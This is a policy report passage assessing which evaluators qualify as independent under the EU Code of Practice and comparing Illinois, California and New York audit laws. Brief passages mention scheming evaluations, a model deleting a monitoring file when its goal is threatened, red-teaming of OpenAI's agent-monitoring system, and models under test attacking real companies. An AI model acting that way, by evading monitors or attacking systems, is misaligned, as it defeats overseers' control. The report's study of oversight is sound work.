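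Moskovitz replied that the shares "are entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit". Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, said the shares had not literally gone to his organisation. These replies address the suggestion of private gain, but the foundation's budget may still depend on the shares.

The last link, from the charities to METR, is the weakest. METR's published list of supporters includes neither Good Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, but it ends with "many others" and includes pooled funds, whose individual donors it doesn't include. A signatory should ask METR what share of its budget comes from donors with large holdings in that signatory and whether those donors can cancel a grant, though this matters more for Anthropic than for Google.

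### Apollo Research after its change of form

Apollo Research tests models for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims its developer did not intend. It used to operate under a nonprofit sponsor. Apollo Research (2026) announced on 20 January that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, a type of American company that has a stated social purpose but can make profits for its shareholders. It had raised money from investors, led by the venture capital firm 50Y, and expected demand to grow beyond what it could meet as a nonprofit.

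The Code has no preference for nonprofits, so the change does not disqualify Apollo. Whether it qualifies depends on its income. Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) says that Apollo generally asks its clients to pay a fair market price. Apollo refuses payment that depends on the result, and it takes no other grants or investments from organisations it evaluates or expects to evaluate. Anyone with a financial interest in a company takes no part in evaluating it.

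These rules are clear, and the ban on contingent fees matches EU audit law, but they do not show what share of Apollo's income comes from each provider. If one provider supplied 60% of it, Apollo would be in the same position as the specialist firm in the earlier example.

Apollo's new products further complicate its independence. It is building tools that monitor AI coding agents, and its first target customers are companies at the frontier of developing or using such agents, including some whose models it evaluates. If a developer bought Apollo's monitoring tool and then engaged Apollo to test for loss of control, the evaluators would have to consider whether a scheming model could escape monitoring, and so would be judging their own employer's product. A critical report could also lose the product team a customer.

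The published norms date from two months before the change of form and do not mention product sales. A signatory could solve the problem in its own case by not buying the tools for a year before and after an evaluation, similar to the rule for platforms and their auditors under the Digital Services Act.

Apollo has reserved one of its three board seats for a "mission director", who is independent of the company and its funders and may put the mission ahead of other considerations. If the board grows to six, Apollo will reserve a second seat. In both cases, mission directors would hold a third of the votes, so the other directors could outvote them. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who has publicly criticized AI companies' power over evaluators, telling NPR that the companies "can almost dictate terms to them".

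Apollo lists security measures including role-based access, logging, physical security and limiting sensitive information to as few people as possible. In November 2025 it was still working towards ISO/IEC 27001 and SOC 2 Type II certification. Without these certifications, a signatory would have to examine Apollo's controls more closely itself.

Apollo's expertise is in scheming evaluations, a field with disputed methods. AISI criticised many of these evaluations for relying on anecdotes, lacking control conditions and drawing exaggerated conclusions, in a paper covered by Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* José Orallo, who researches AI evaluation at Cambridge, agreed, calling the science "non-existent". Researchers in the field reply that extreme scenarios are useful because they show what a model can do, even if they do not prove that it would misbehave in ordinary use.

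That defence works for a study meant to show that a behaviour is possible. A signatory deciding whether to release a model also needs to know how likely the behaviour is, which requires a comparison. Suppose a model deletes a monitoring file in 12 of 100 runs when the file threatens its goal. If it also deletes the file in 10 of 100 runs when nothing is at stake, it may just be careless with files. Apollo, or any other evaluator testing for scheming, should include such a control in its plan.

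### Four smaller cases

SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, reported in its AEF-1 disclosure that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days with GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio got four and reduced the scope of its assessment. The Code suggests 20 business days.

The short testing time does not make SecureBio less qualified, because the provider is responsible for allowing enough time. SecureBio's openness about the shortfall also counts in its favour. But a signatory could not present the narrower test as a full evaluation of biological risk, let alone of CBRN risk.

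SecureBio's experience seems common. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get only 10 to 14 days' notice before a release.

Transluce is also a nonprofit. Its most relevant work here is its report on how models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, behave around mental health. The Code's harmful manipulation risk concerns large populations and people who make high-stakes decisions, so it differs from the serious harm a model does by worsening one user's delusions. Experience testing conversations would help in evaluating both, but Transluce would still need people who know how persuasion works on voters or officials.

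Conrad Stosz, Transluce's head of governance, also chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, so Transluce can influence the standard it uses to report on its own independence. This is normal in a young industry, but signatories should not treat a completed checklist as outside verification of an evaluator's independence.

Redwood Research is a nonprofit that focuses on the risk of people losing control of AI. One of its employees and one from METR spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal agents, and found several new weaknesses. This is relevant experience for evaluating loss of control. A signatory should also ask Redwood for an example of a model evaluation, because a weakness in the monitoring exists whether or not the model ever tries to exploit it.

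Redwood could complement METR. However, the two have worked together so closely that engaging both would not give a signatory two fully separate opinions.

FAR.AI is the hardest to judge. Its chief executive, Adam Gleave, signed the AI Evaluator Forum's letter on embedded evaluators in a personal capacity. His signature shows an interest in good evaluation but is little evidence of FAR.AI's qualifications. A signatory of the Code would have to ask FAR.AI for evidence on every criterion, starting with its legal form and a past evaluation of the same risk.

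### How the six compare

In the table, "met" means that public evidence supports the criterion, "doubtful" means that the evidence is mixed or incomplete, and "not shown" means that a signatory would have to ask the organisation. An organisation with several "not shown" entries may well qualify once it has answered.

| Organisation and form | Expertise | Information security | Confidentiality | Independence from providers |
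|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR, nonprofit | Met for loss of control: published methods and tests of 2026 models | Met for access through an interface, doubtful for holding parameters: two near misses in 2026 | Met: signs agreements and restricts who sees what | Met on fees: takes none. Doubtful on free credits, and on control where a provider approves publication |
| Apollo Research, public benefit corporation | Met for scheming, though the field's methods are disputed | Doubtful: lists controls, but certification was unfinished in November 2025 | Met in principle: restricts access and redacts sensitive information | Doubtful: charges market rates and sells products to similar customers |
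| Transluce, nonprofit | Doubtful for manipulation: has tested a related behaviour | Not shown | Not shown | Doubtful: reports under AEF-1, but a co-author had consulted for OpenAI |
| SecureBio, nonprofit | Met for biology: tested GPT-6 Astra. Not shown for the rest of CBRN | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown: reports under AEF-1, but its income from providers needs checking |
| Redwood Research, nonprofit | Doubtful for loss of control: has tested monitoring systems | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |
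| FAR.AI, form to be confirmed | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown |

METR would qualify to evaluate loss-of-control risk under a contract without a general right of approval. Apollo might qualify to evaluate the scheming part of that risk, depending on its accounts. SecureBio is a promising candidate for biology if its security and finances prove adequate.

### Risks without a clearly qualified nonprofit

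Cyber offence is the most obvious gap, and commercial firms and governments fill it. One such firm, Irregular, has tested models for Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson calling Irregular "an independent testing company Meta uses", but that independence needs checking. If those four developers were Irregular's only customers and paid equal amounts, each would supply 25% of its income. The real split may be quite different, so a signatory should ask to see Irregular's accounts, as well as evidence that it has fixed the problems behind the 2026 incidents.

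Of the CBRN risks, SecureBio covers only biological ones, and none of the six has shown expertise in chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons. RAND, a much larger nonprofit research institute, would be a sensible place to look for this expertise, since it shared a grant of about $38 million with METR in 2024 to develop tests for dangerous capabilities. Government institutes have an advantage with nuclear and chemical weapons because they can work with classified information. Without it, a private team might not know which details a model should be unable to provide.

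Evaluation nonprofits cover harmful manipulation less than the other risks. Most experts on mass persuasion work in universities, and Anka Reuel of Stanford pointed out to NPR that academics can be evaluators without joining an evaluation organisation. The Code also allows individuals to be evaluators. A signatory could pair political scientists or psychologists with a team that knows how to test models, such as Transluce.

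If nobody arranges such partnerships, providers are more likely to claim that they searched and found no qualified evaluator for manipulation than for any other risk. The AI Office should scrutinise those claims most closely, because it might still be possible to put together a qualified team in time even if no established organisation exists.

Large consultancies could also enter the market. In September 2026, Anthropic announced the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator. Accenture also works with another part of Anthropic to promote Anthropic's AI tools to businesses, and NPR found that neither company's press release addressed the potential conflict. Accenture would probably pass a test based on the share of its income that comes from Anthropic, but fail the forum's condition on other business with the company. The arrangement does not show that Accenture can test a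 model for any of the four risks.

### Whether a government institute counts

AISI, the best-known public evaluator, has tested OpenAI's models for offensive cyber capabilities. It should count as independent and external under the Code's definition because it is an organisation, it does not depend on any provider for money, and no provider appoints its managers. The definition does not exclude public bodies.

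The drafters' decision to drop the AI Office as a possible tester doesn't change this. The Office has a special reason not to test models, because it would then have to judge a risk assessment that relied on its own tests.

*In-House Evaluation is Not Enough*, a talk published by FAR.AI, defines third-party evaluators more strictly. It classes AISI as a "second party", along with the outside testers OpenAI recruits for its red-teaming network. It reserves the term "third party" for the much wider group of users, journalists, researchers and ethical hackers who can report flaws without an invitation.

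That distinction is useful because an invited tester sees what the company chooses to show. For example, AISI could not insist on testing Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 before release. But METR and SecureBio also test unreleased models by invitation, so the same reasoning would make them second parties. The Code can't be read as excluding everyone whom a provider invites, since under Appendix 3.5 signatories are to engage the evaluators themselves. The wider group is closer to the evaluators who get access after release under Measure 3.5.

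A government institute may have loyalties that the definition does not cover. Ministers may want a domestic AI company to succeed, or may have just signed a large contract to use its models in public services. A provider might also worry that the institute would pass details of its model to the country's intelligence agencies. This is a confidentiality concern, and the agreement should name the parts of government that can receive the information. If national law prevents the institute from keeping to those limits, it does not meet the Code's third condition.

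An institute must also be free to report to the signatory and the AI Office. If it finds that a model can help build a chemical weapon and classifies the result, the signatory may have nothing useful to put in its Model Report, and the AI Office could not check the finding. Before the work begins, the institute and the signatory should agree that the institute will provide an unclassified summary covering at least the level of risk, the methods used and whether the safeguards held.

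Public institutes are also not fully separate from the nonprofits, because AISI helps to fund METR. A signatory that engages both AISI and METR to test for loss of control gets two teams with different staff and methods. The funding hardly matters if their results disagree, but if they agree, the signatory should mention it in its Model Report so that the AI Office does not treat the results as unconnected.

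## What Illinois, California and New York require of outside auditors

A developer that has found an evaluator for the EU may also need an auditor for Illinois. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) explains that laws such as California's and New York's generally require developers to assess their risks and disclose how they manage them. Illinois also requires a yearly outside audit. California regulates people who audit AI systems but does not require developers to hire them, and New York dropped an audit requirement before finalising its law.

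The Illinois check is a compliance audit rather than a model evaluation.

### Which companies Illinois covers

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that the governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the audit requirement starts a year later.

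The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an audit of "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with their affiliates, had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. The Illinois computing threshold is ten times the one at which the EU presumes systemic risk, though it also counts computing for later fine-tuning.

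The two regimes therefore cover different companies. A signatory with $300 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would need an outside evaluator under the Code but no auditor in Illinois. Meta has not signed the Code, but it would still need an audit in Illinois if one of its models is above the threshold.

### What the Illinois auditor examines

The auditor checks whether a large developer complies with Section 10 of the Act. That section requires the developer to publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The developer must also publish a report on each new model, send the state's emergency management agency regular summaries of the risks from its internal use of models, and make no materially false or misleading statements about any of this.

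A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

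The mandatory audit does not cover the duty to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours (Section 15) or the protection of whistleblowers (Section 20). An auditor would check whether the framework has a procedure for responding to incidents, but would not have to check whether a report about a particular incident reached the state on time.

The Act does not require the auditor to test a model. Outside testing can still affect the audit, because the framework must describe how the company uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. A company can make its audit easier by promising less in that description. Suppose the framework promises an outside test for biological risk before every release, and the company releases two models but has only one tested. The auditor would have to report a material deviation. If the framework had said only that the company "may consult outside experts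 where useful", the same conduct would comply.

The first audits may also have little to examine. Companies must have a framework and retain an auditor from the same day, 1 January 2028, so an auditor who started that month would find hardly any record of whether the company had followed its framework. An audit later in the year would be more informative.

### Who can carry out the audit

The developer chooses the auditor and pays the fee, which may not depend on the result. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" and have demonstrated competence, including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety.

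This wording suits a large accounting firm, which already knows how to audit and can hire safety researchers. It is harder to meet for a nonprofit that tests models, whose staff know the technology but may never have audited a company's internal controls. Malackowski and Malackowski (2026) wrote in *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* that the Act "describes a profession that does not exist". The Act creates no licence, register or disciplinary body for auditors. As under the Code, the developer is the first to judge whether an auditor is competent, but the Act does not require it to explain its choice to anyone.

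The Act bars an auditor if either side "has a financial interest in the other party". It doesn't define a financial interest, but shares clearly count, and a normal fee can't, because the next sentence allows the developer to pay one. The Act sets no minimum amount, so it would apparently bar an auditor that owned €5,000 of the developer's shares but not one that got most of its income from the developer.

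The rule also does not cover donors. If a shareholder in the developer funds a nonprofit auditor, neither the developer nor the auditor owns any part of the other. Under a separate provision, each large developer must file a yearly statement, which for a privately held company lists everyone who owns 5% or more of it. This gives the state some information about such links, but a donor with a 1% stake would not appear, even if the stake was worth billions.

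### Access, publication and fines in Illinois

The auditor has a right to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of everything the company published under the Act. To protect its secrets, the company may require the auditor to read documents on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying.

The Act doesn't specify whether "materials" include the model itself. Suppose a company claims in its framework that a filter blocks 99% of dangerous questions about biology. The auditor can ask for the company's test records, but sending the model 1,000 such questions would be a better check. The auditor could argue that access to the model is reasonably necessary, and the company could reply that a model is not a document. The auditor should settle the point in the contract.

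The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. It must also describe the auditor's methods, name everyone who worked on the audit, and disclose any conflicts of interest they have, such as a job offer from the developer.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the emergency management agency and the Attorney General. It has to describe and justify its redactions. The two offices can also ask for access to the report, but the company may still redact it. This gives the public more access, and the regulator less, than the Code's rules on Model Reports do.

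In Illinois, a company that skips the audit faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Only the Attorney General can sue. Under the EU's AI Act, a company with $20 billion in turnover could be fined up to 3% of that turnover, or $600 million. If a thorough audit cost $1.5 million, paying a first Illinois fine would be cheaper, although a company that did this openly would attract a lot of attention and could expect a larger fine the next year.

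A company that fails to follow its own framework commits a violation and faces the same maximum fines. A critical audit report is not itself a violation, but its findings could become evidence against the company that paid for it.

### California's disclosure law

The California Legislature passed the state's main law on frontier models, *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a year earlier. The governor approved it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect at the start of 2026. It applies to companies above the same computing and revenue thresholds, and Illinois borrowed many of its obligations.

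Latham & Watkins note that SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they use third parties but does not require them to undergo an audit. The framework covers the company's general approach, and the report on each new model summarises how far third-party evaluators were involved, so a company could comply by reporting that none were.

The law sets no requirements for evaluators' expertise or independence and does not guarantee them access. A company could use an evaluator that gets 60% of its income from that company and report the work as third-party involvement without disclosing the financial tie. The disclosure is therefore most useful for finding out whom a developer has worked with. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, for example if a company publishes no report.

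### The auditor registry in AB 1405

Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more bills on independent audits and assessments of AI, AB 1405 and SB 813, on 9 September 2026, according to CIO Dive. Both regulate outside auditors and assessors rather than the developers.

California's AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. The enacted text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2029 to set it up. From that date, nobody may offer, sell or carry out a "covered AI audit", meaning an audit of the controls, processes or systems an organisation needs to comply with state law, without registering. The definition is not limited to frontier models, so it could also cover an audit of a small company's hiring software if state law requires controls on that software.

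Testing a model for the Code would normally fall outside this definition. An evaluator who measures whether a model can break into a network is not auditing compliance with California law. If the company also hired the evaluator to check whether it had followed its SB 53 framework, the evaluator would need to register for that part of the work.

Registration is little evidence of expertise. An applicant gives its contact details, the California laws it audits under, any certifications, a description of up to 500 words, and its standard operating procedure. The agency must state on its website that registration is not an endorsement. A developer can use the registry to check that an auditor may legally work in California, but must assess the auditor's quality itself.

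The rules of conduct are more demanding:

- An auditor may have no financial, business, employment or other relationship that could reasonably be expected to impair its independence. A reasonable fee for the audit is not enough to disqualify it.
- It may not audit its own work, including any system, control or assessment it designed or carried out for the client.
- Nobody may seek, negotiate or accept a job with the client while working on the audit.
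- For 12 months after leaving the client, a former employee may not help audit anything for which they had material responsibility there or in which they played a material part.
- The team as a whole must have the knowledge and skills for the audit.

If METR's assessment of Anthropic had been a covered audit, the third rule would have prohibited the job talks that Bak-Coleman criticised, even if they had been disclosed.

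An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with a client until 12 months after the audit. The enacted ban ends with the audit, so an auditor can ask the client for a job as soon as the audit is over. An auditor who already plans to do this has the same incentive to please the client as one who asks during the audit.

The law treats licensed accountants who follow their profession's own standards as meeting its rules on independence and the content of reports. They still have to register, and California's accountancy board investigates when the agency finds that an accountant has violated the law. This avoids making accountants follow two sets of rules, but the professional standards were not designed for AI, and a nonprofit that competes with an accounting firm has to follow the detailed list.

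AB 1405 gives auditors no right of access but requires them to report any material gaps in their access to evidence or systems. The report goes to the client, and the law does not require the client to publish it or send it to the state. Auditors who break the rules can lose their registration after a chance to correct the problem, and the agency can refer them to the Attorney General.

### Independent verification organisations in SB 813

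SB 813 lets the same agency designate some auditors as "independent verification organizations", or IVOs. The agency must publish the criteria by 1 January 2028. An IVO must have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems, which makes it more like the Code's evaluator than like an ordinary auditor.

The law's wording on independence, as given in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), strongly resembles the Code's. The agency must consider whether an applicant has "no operational or management dependence" on the company it assesses and is otherwise free from that company's control in reaching conclusions. This wording omits "financial" dependence, which comes first in the Code's definition. Another clause covers whether the organisation ensures that financial relationships do not affect its judgement, and allows payment at reasonable market rates if the amount doesn't depend on the result.

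The difference matters for an organisation that depends financially on one large customer. The Code disqualifies it, however well it manages the conflict. In California, it could try to show that good internal rules protect its judgement, though the agency may still limit income from one client when it writes the criteria.

The law expressly does not require developers to use an IVO or get a covered audit in order to develop or sell AI in California. A developer might still want to do so for commercial reasons, or because an audit that follows an identified standard counts as relevant but not conclusive evidence if someone later sues over harm from the model.

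It is also unclear how much testing IVOs will do before a model's release. An article reproduced by the California State Senate describes them as organisations that can test frontier models before release. But the enacted criteria refer to an AI system or model "in operation", which better describes one already in use. The agency could clarify this in its criteria.

Applicants will have to submit their qualifications and proposed methods. Once designated, they report every year on their standards and any funding changes that affect their independence. The agency must consider conflicts of interest, false statements and cybersecurity lapses, among other factors, when it decides whether to end a designation. An evaluator with poor containment would be an obvious candidate for review after the 2026 incidents in which models under test attacked real companies.

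Descriptions of the bill from before its final amendments are unreliable. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes a version with a new state commission and two levels of standards, one for legal compliance and a higher one for safety. The enacted law has neither and leaves the work to an existing agency, which must consult AI companies, safety experts and others.

### New York without an audit

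New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments* (2026). The amendment brought the law closer to California's, reduced the penalties and moved the start of enforcement to 1 January 2027. The law now applies to frontier models developed or operated in New York by large developers with more than $500 million in revenue.

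MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations* (2026) reports that earlier drafts of New York's law required third-party audits but the final version does not. As in California, developers describe their use of third parties, but they decide whether to engage any and on what terms. The law gives those third parties no right of access.

New York does have more provisions for supervising the developers themselves. The amendment added reporting and registration requirements and created an office within the Department of Financial Services to handle the reports, according to MLex's *New York expands requirements of state's AI transparency law* (2026). The registration is for developers, so it does not help anyone find or check an auditor. As in Illinois, the maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

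A bill introduced on 15 May 2026 would restore outside verification. Smith Moses (2026) lists it as referred to committee, so it is not law. The text published by the New York State Senate would bar the verifier and the developer from holding a financial stake in each other, as in Illinois. But the verifier, not the developer, would publish the summary, within 60 days. The Attorney General could inspect an unredacted copy. This would make it harder for a developer to present a critical audit as a good one.

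Litigation or a federal law could still change any of these state rules. MultiState suggests that New York's narrower scope may help its law withstand legal challenges. The Illinois General Assembly planned for federal action by letting developers comply with a designated federal rule instead, provided that rule requires an equivalent independent audit. A developer should check for new court rulings before signing a multi-year audit contract.

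### The Code and the state laws compared

The table leaves out SB 53 and the RAISE Act, since neither sets requirements for the outsiders a developer uses.

| | EU Code | Illinois SB 315 | California AB 1405 | California SB 813 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal form | Voluntary code | Statute, binding on large developers | Statute, binding on auditors | Statute, but designation is optional |
| Work | Model evaluation | Compliance audit | Compliance audit | Risk assessment, which may include model tests |
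| Independence | No financial, operational or management dependence, and no control by the provider | No financial interest in either direction | No relationship likely to impair independence, and no audit of one's own work | No operational or management dependence, no control, and managed financial conflicts |
| Proof of expertise | Knowledge of the risk and experience in testing, explained in the Model Report | Demonstrated competence, in no set form | Skills within the team, with no examination before registration | Application to a state agency |
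| Access | Adequate access to the model, information, time and resources | Materials reasonably necessary for the audit | No right, but the auditor reports gaps | No right |
| Public registration | None | None for auditors | Registry by 2029 | Criteria for designation by 2028 |
| Exemptions | Similarly safe or safer models, and failed searches | Smaller developers, and those under an equivalent federal rule | Accountants may follow their own professional rules instead | No developer has to use an IVO |

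A signatory of the Code that searches early and finds no qualified evaluator can release its model without one. Illinois makes no allowance for a failed search, so a developer with no auditor in 2028 is in violation. The legislature allowed about 18 months for auditors to enter the market. If too few do, developers will probably hire whoever is available, and a vague competence requirement makes that easy.

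Illinois also requires an audit every year, even if the company releases nothing. Under the Code, whether a company needs an outside evaluator depends mostly on whether a new model is riskier than earlier ones. A company that stopped releasing models but used a powerful one internally might go years without an outside evaluation of it, while its Illinois auditor would still check how the company managed the risks of internal use.

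### One nonprofit under each regime

The nonprofit from earlier in the report gets €400,000 of its €10 million budget, or 4%, from a fee the provider pays. The specialist firm gets 60% of its income from the same provider. In this example, both have the necessary expertise, and neither owns any part of the provider or is partly owned by it.

| Regime | Nonprofit | Specialist firm |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code | Independent, if it also has contractual safeguards and a conflict-of-interest policy | Not independent |
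| Illinois SB 315 | Allowed | Allowed |
| California AB 1405 | Allowed | Doubtful |
| California SB 813 | Probably eligible | Depends on the agency's criteria |
| California SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No test | No test |

The nonprofit passes wherever there is a test, but for different reasons. It passes under the Code because it could keep operating without the fee. In Illinois the size of the fee makes no difference, and the specialist firm passes too.

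Suppose the nonprofit inherits €20,000 of the provider's shares, equal to 0.2% of its annual budget. It is no more dependent on the provider than before and can still qualify under the Code. In Illinois, it apparently cannot be the provider's auditor until it sells the shares. The Illinois rule is easy to check and excludes people who profit directly from a good result, but it does not exclude those who need the client's next payment. That need is a stronger incentive for the specialist firm than €20,000 in shares would be for the nonprofit.

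AB 1405 could apply to both problems because it covers any relationship likely to impair independence, but a reasonable audit fee alone does not count against an auditor. The firm could rely on that exception if its 60% came entirely from auditing the provider, but not if most of the money came from designing the provider's safety systems. In that case, the ban on auditing its own work might also apply.

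Free computing credits complicate the result. In a real case of similar size, METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 in credits that OpenAI provided free, according to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*. If the nonprofit kept €400,000 in unused credits for its own research, it would hold something valuable that only the provider could honour. An Illinois court might consider that a financial interest, so returning the credits would be safer.

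The nonprofit could still fail to qualify in Illinois, because experience with model tests, which the €400,000 pays for, does not show that it can carry out an audit to generally accepted standards. To address this, it could hire an experienced auditor or work under an accounting firm.

### Whether one engagement could satisfy both the EU and Illinois

A developer could sign a single contract covering the Code and the Illinois law, but it would have to pay for a model evaluation and a compliance audit. Illinois accepts only federal laws, regulations and guidance as substitutes, so complying with the Code cannot replace the audit.

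Suppose a developer plans to release a model in September 2028. Outside evaluators test it for the four risks in June and July, and the developer uses their results to decide on the release. In November, an auditor checks whether the developer followed its framework during the year. The evaluators' reports would be good evidence for that audit, because the auditor could compare their dates with the date of the decision and see whether the developer had dealt with the problems the evaluators found.

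If the evaluators and the auditor belong to the same organisation, the auditor must judge whether its colleagues' work met the framework's standard. Illinois does not forbid this. California's AB 1405 would forbid it from 2029 if the audit also covered compliance with California law, because an auditor may not assess its own work under that bill. Most companies that need an Illinois auditor are also subject to SB 53 and could reasonably want one audit for both states. They can avoid the problem by using different organisations for the evaluation and the audit.

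The provider's combined payments are a smaller concern, because another €350,000 for the audit would raise its share of the nonprofit's income from 4% to about 7%.

Under the Code, evaluators control the publication of their findings, subject to confidentiality, whereas Illinois requires the developer to publish the auditor's report, including its methods. The Illinois law permits redactions to protect the developer's trade secrets but does not mention the auditor's. If a joint report described an evaluator's secret test questions, the evaluator could not be sure that the developer was allowed to remove them. Writing two separate reports solves this, because the Illinois report can refer to the model tests without reproducing them.

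Record-keeping could also be a problem in an audit for both states. Illinois lets the developer stop an auditor from copying or keeping documents, while a registered auditor in California must keep the documents that support its results for at least ten years. The developer would have to relax any such restrictions before the auditor could comply with California's rule.

The evaluator's conflict-of-interest policy, its list of staff and past employers, and its security documents would be useful under both regimes. The board could also use the audit report as the outside advice on risk management that the Code suggests. If the same developer wants to use an IVO in California, SB 813 directs the agency to accept existing reports where practicable, provided they meet its requirements.

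### How assessment rules can fail

A rule may not make anyone safer even if companies follow it. In September 2026, the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* warned that a badly designed system of outside assessment could overlook the most important ways risks arise, neglect the harms that affect people most, or "do more to protect AI companies than people".

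The Center, an American nonprofit that works on technology and civil rights, cites as an example a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools. The law appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much. It applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement, so an employer can decide that a recruiter has the final say and skip an audit that might have revealed discrimination to the people affected.

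The Illinois audit has a similar weakness, since the company writes much of the standard it is audited against. A strict framework exposes a company to more findings than a lenient one. But the Act limits how lenient a framework can be by listing ten subjects it must cover. Frameworks are also public, so outsiders can criticise a weak one. The audit also covers internal use, which the Code's outside evaluations can miss.

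The Code covers neglected harms better than the Illinois definition does, because it includes harmful manipulation of large populations, which is not one of the definition's three routes to catastrophe. The Illinois definition's focus on single incidents also leaves out harms that add up over many incidents. If a model gave dangerous medical advice that killed 200 people one at a time, no single incident would exceed 50 deaths, so the audit would not need to cover it. Some limit is reasonable, because an auditor who had to examine every possible harm would examine few of them well. Other laws would have to deal with the more common harms.

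The risk that an audit will shield a company is greatest when the public can see that it took place but not what it found. A company in California could announce that a registered auditor had examined its systems and keep the report private. It could also use an audit under SB 813 as evidence in its favour in court, although a claimant could respond with evidence that the auditor saw too little. Illinois reduces this risk by requiring the company to publish the report, along with the auditor's conflicts of interest and methods. If the published copy is heavily redacted, readers will still have to decide how much of the company's account to believe.
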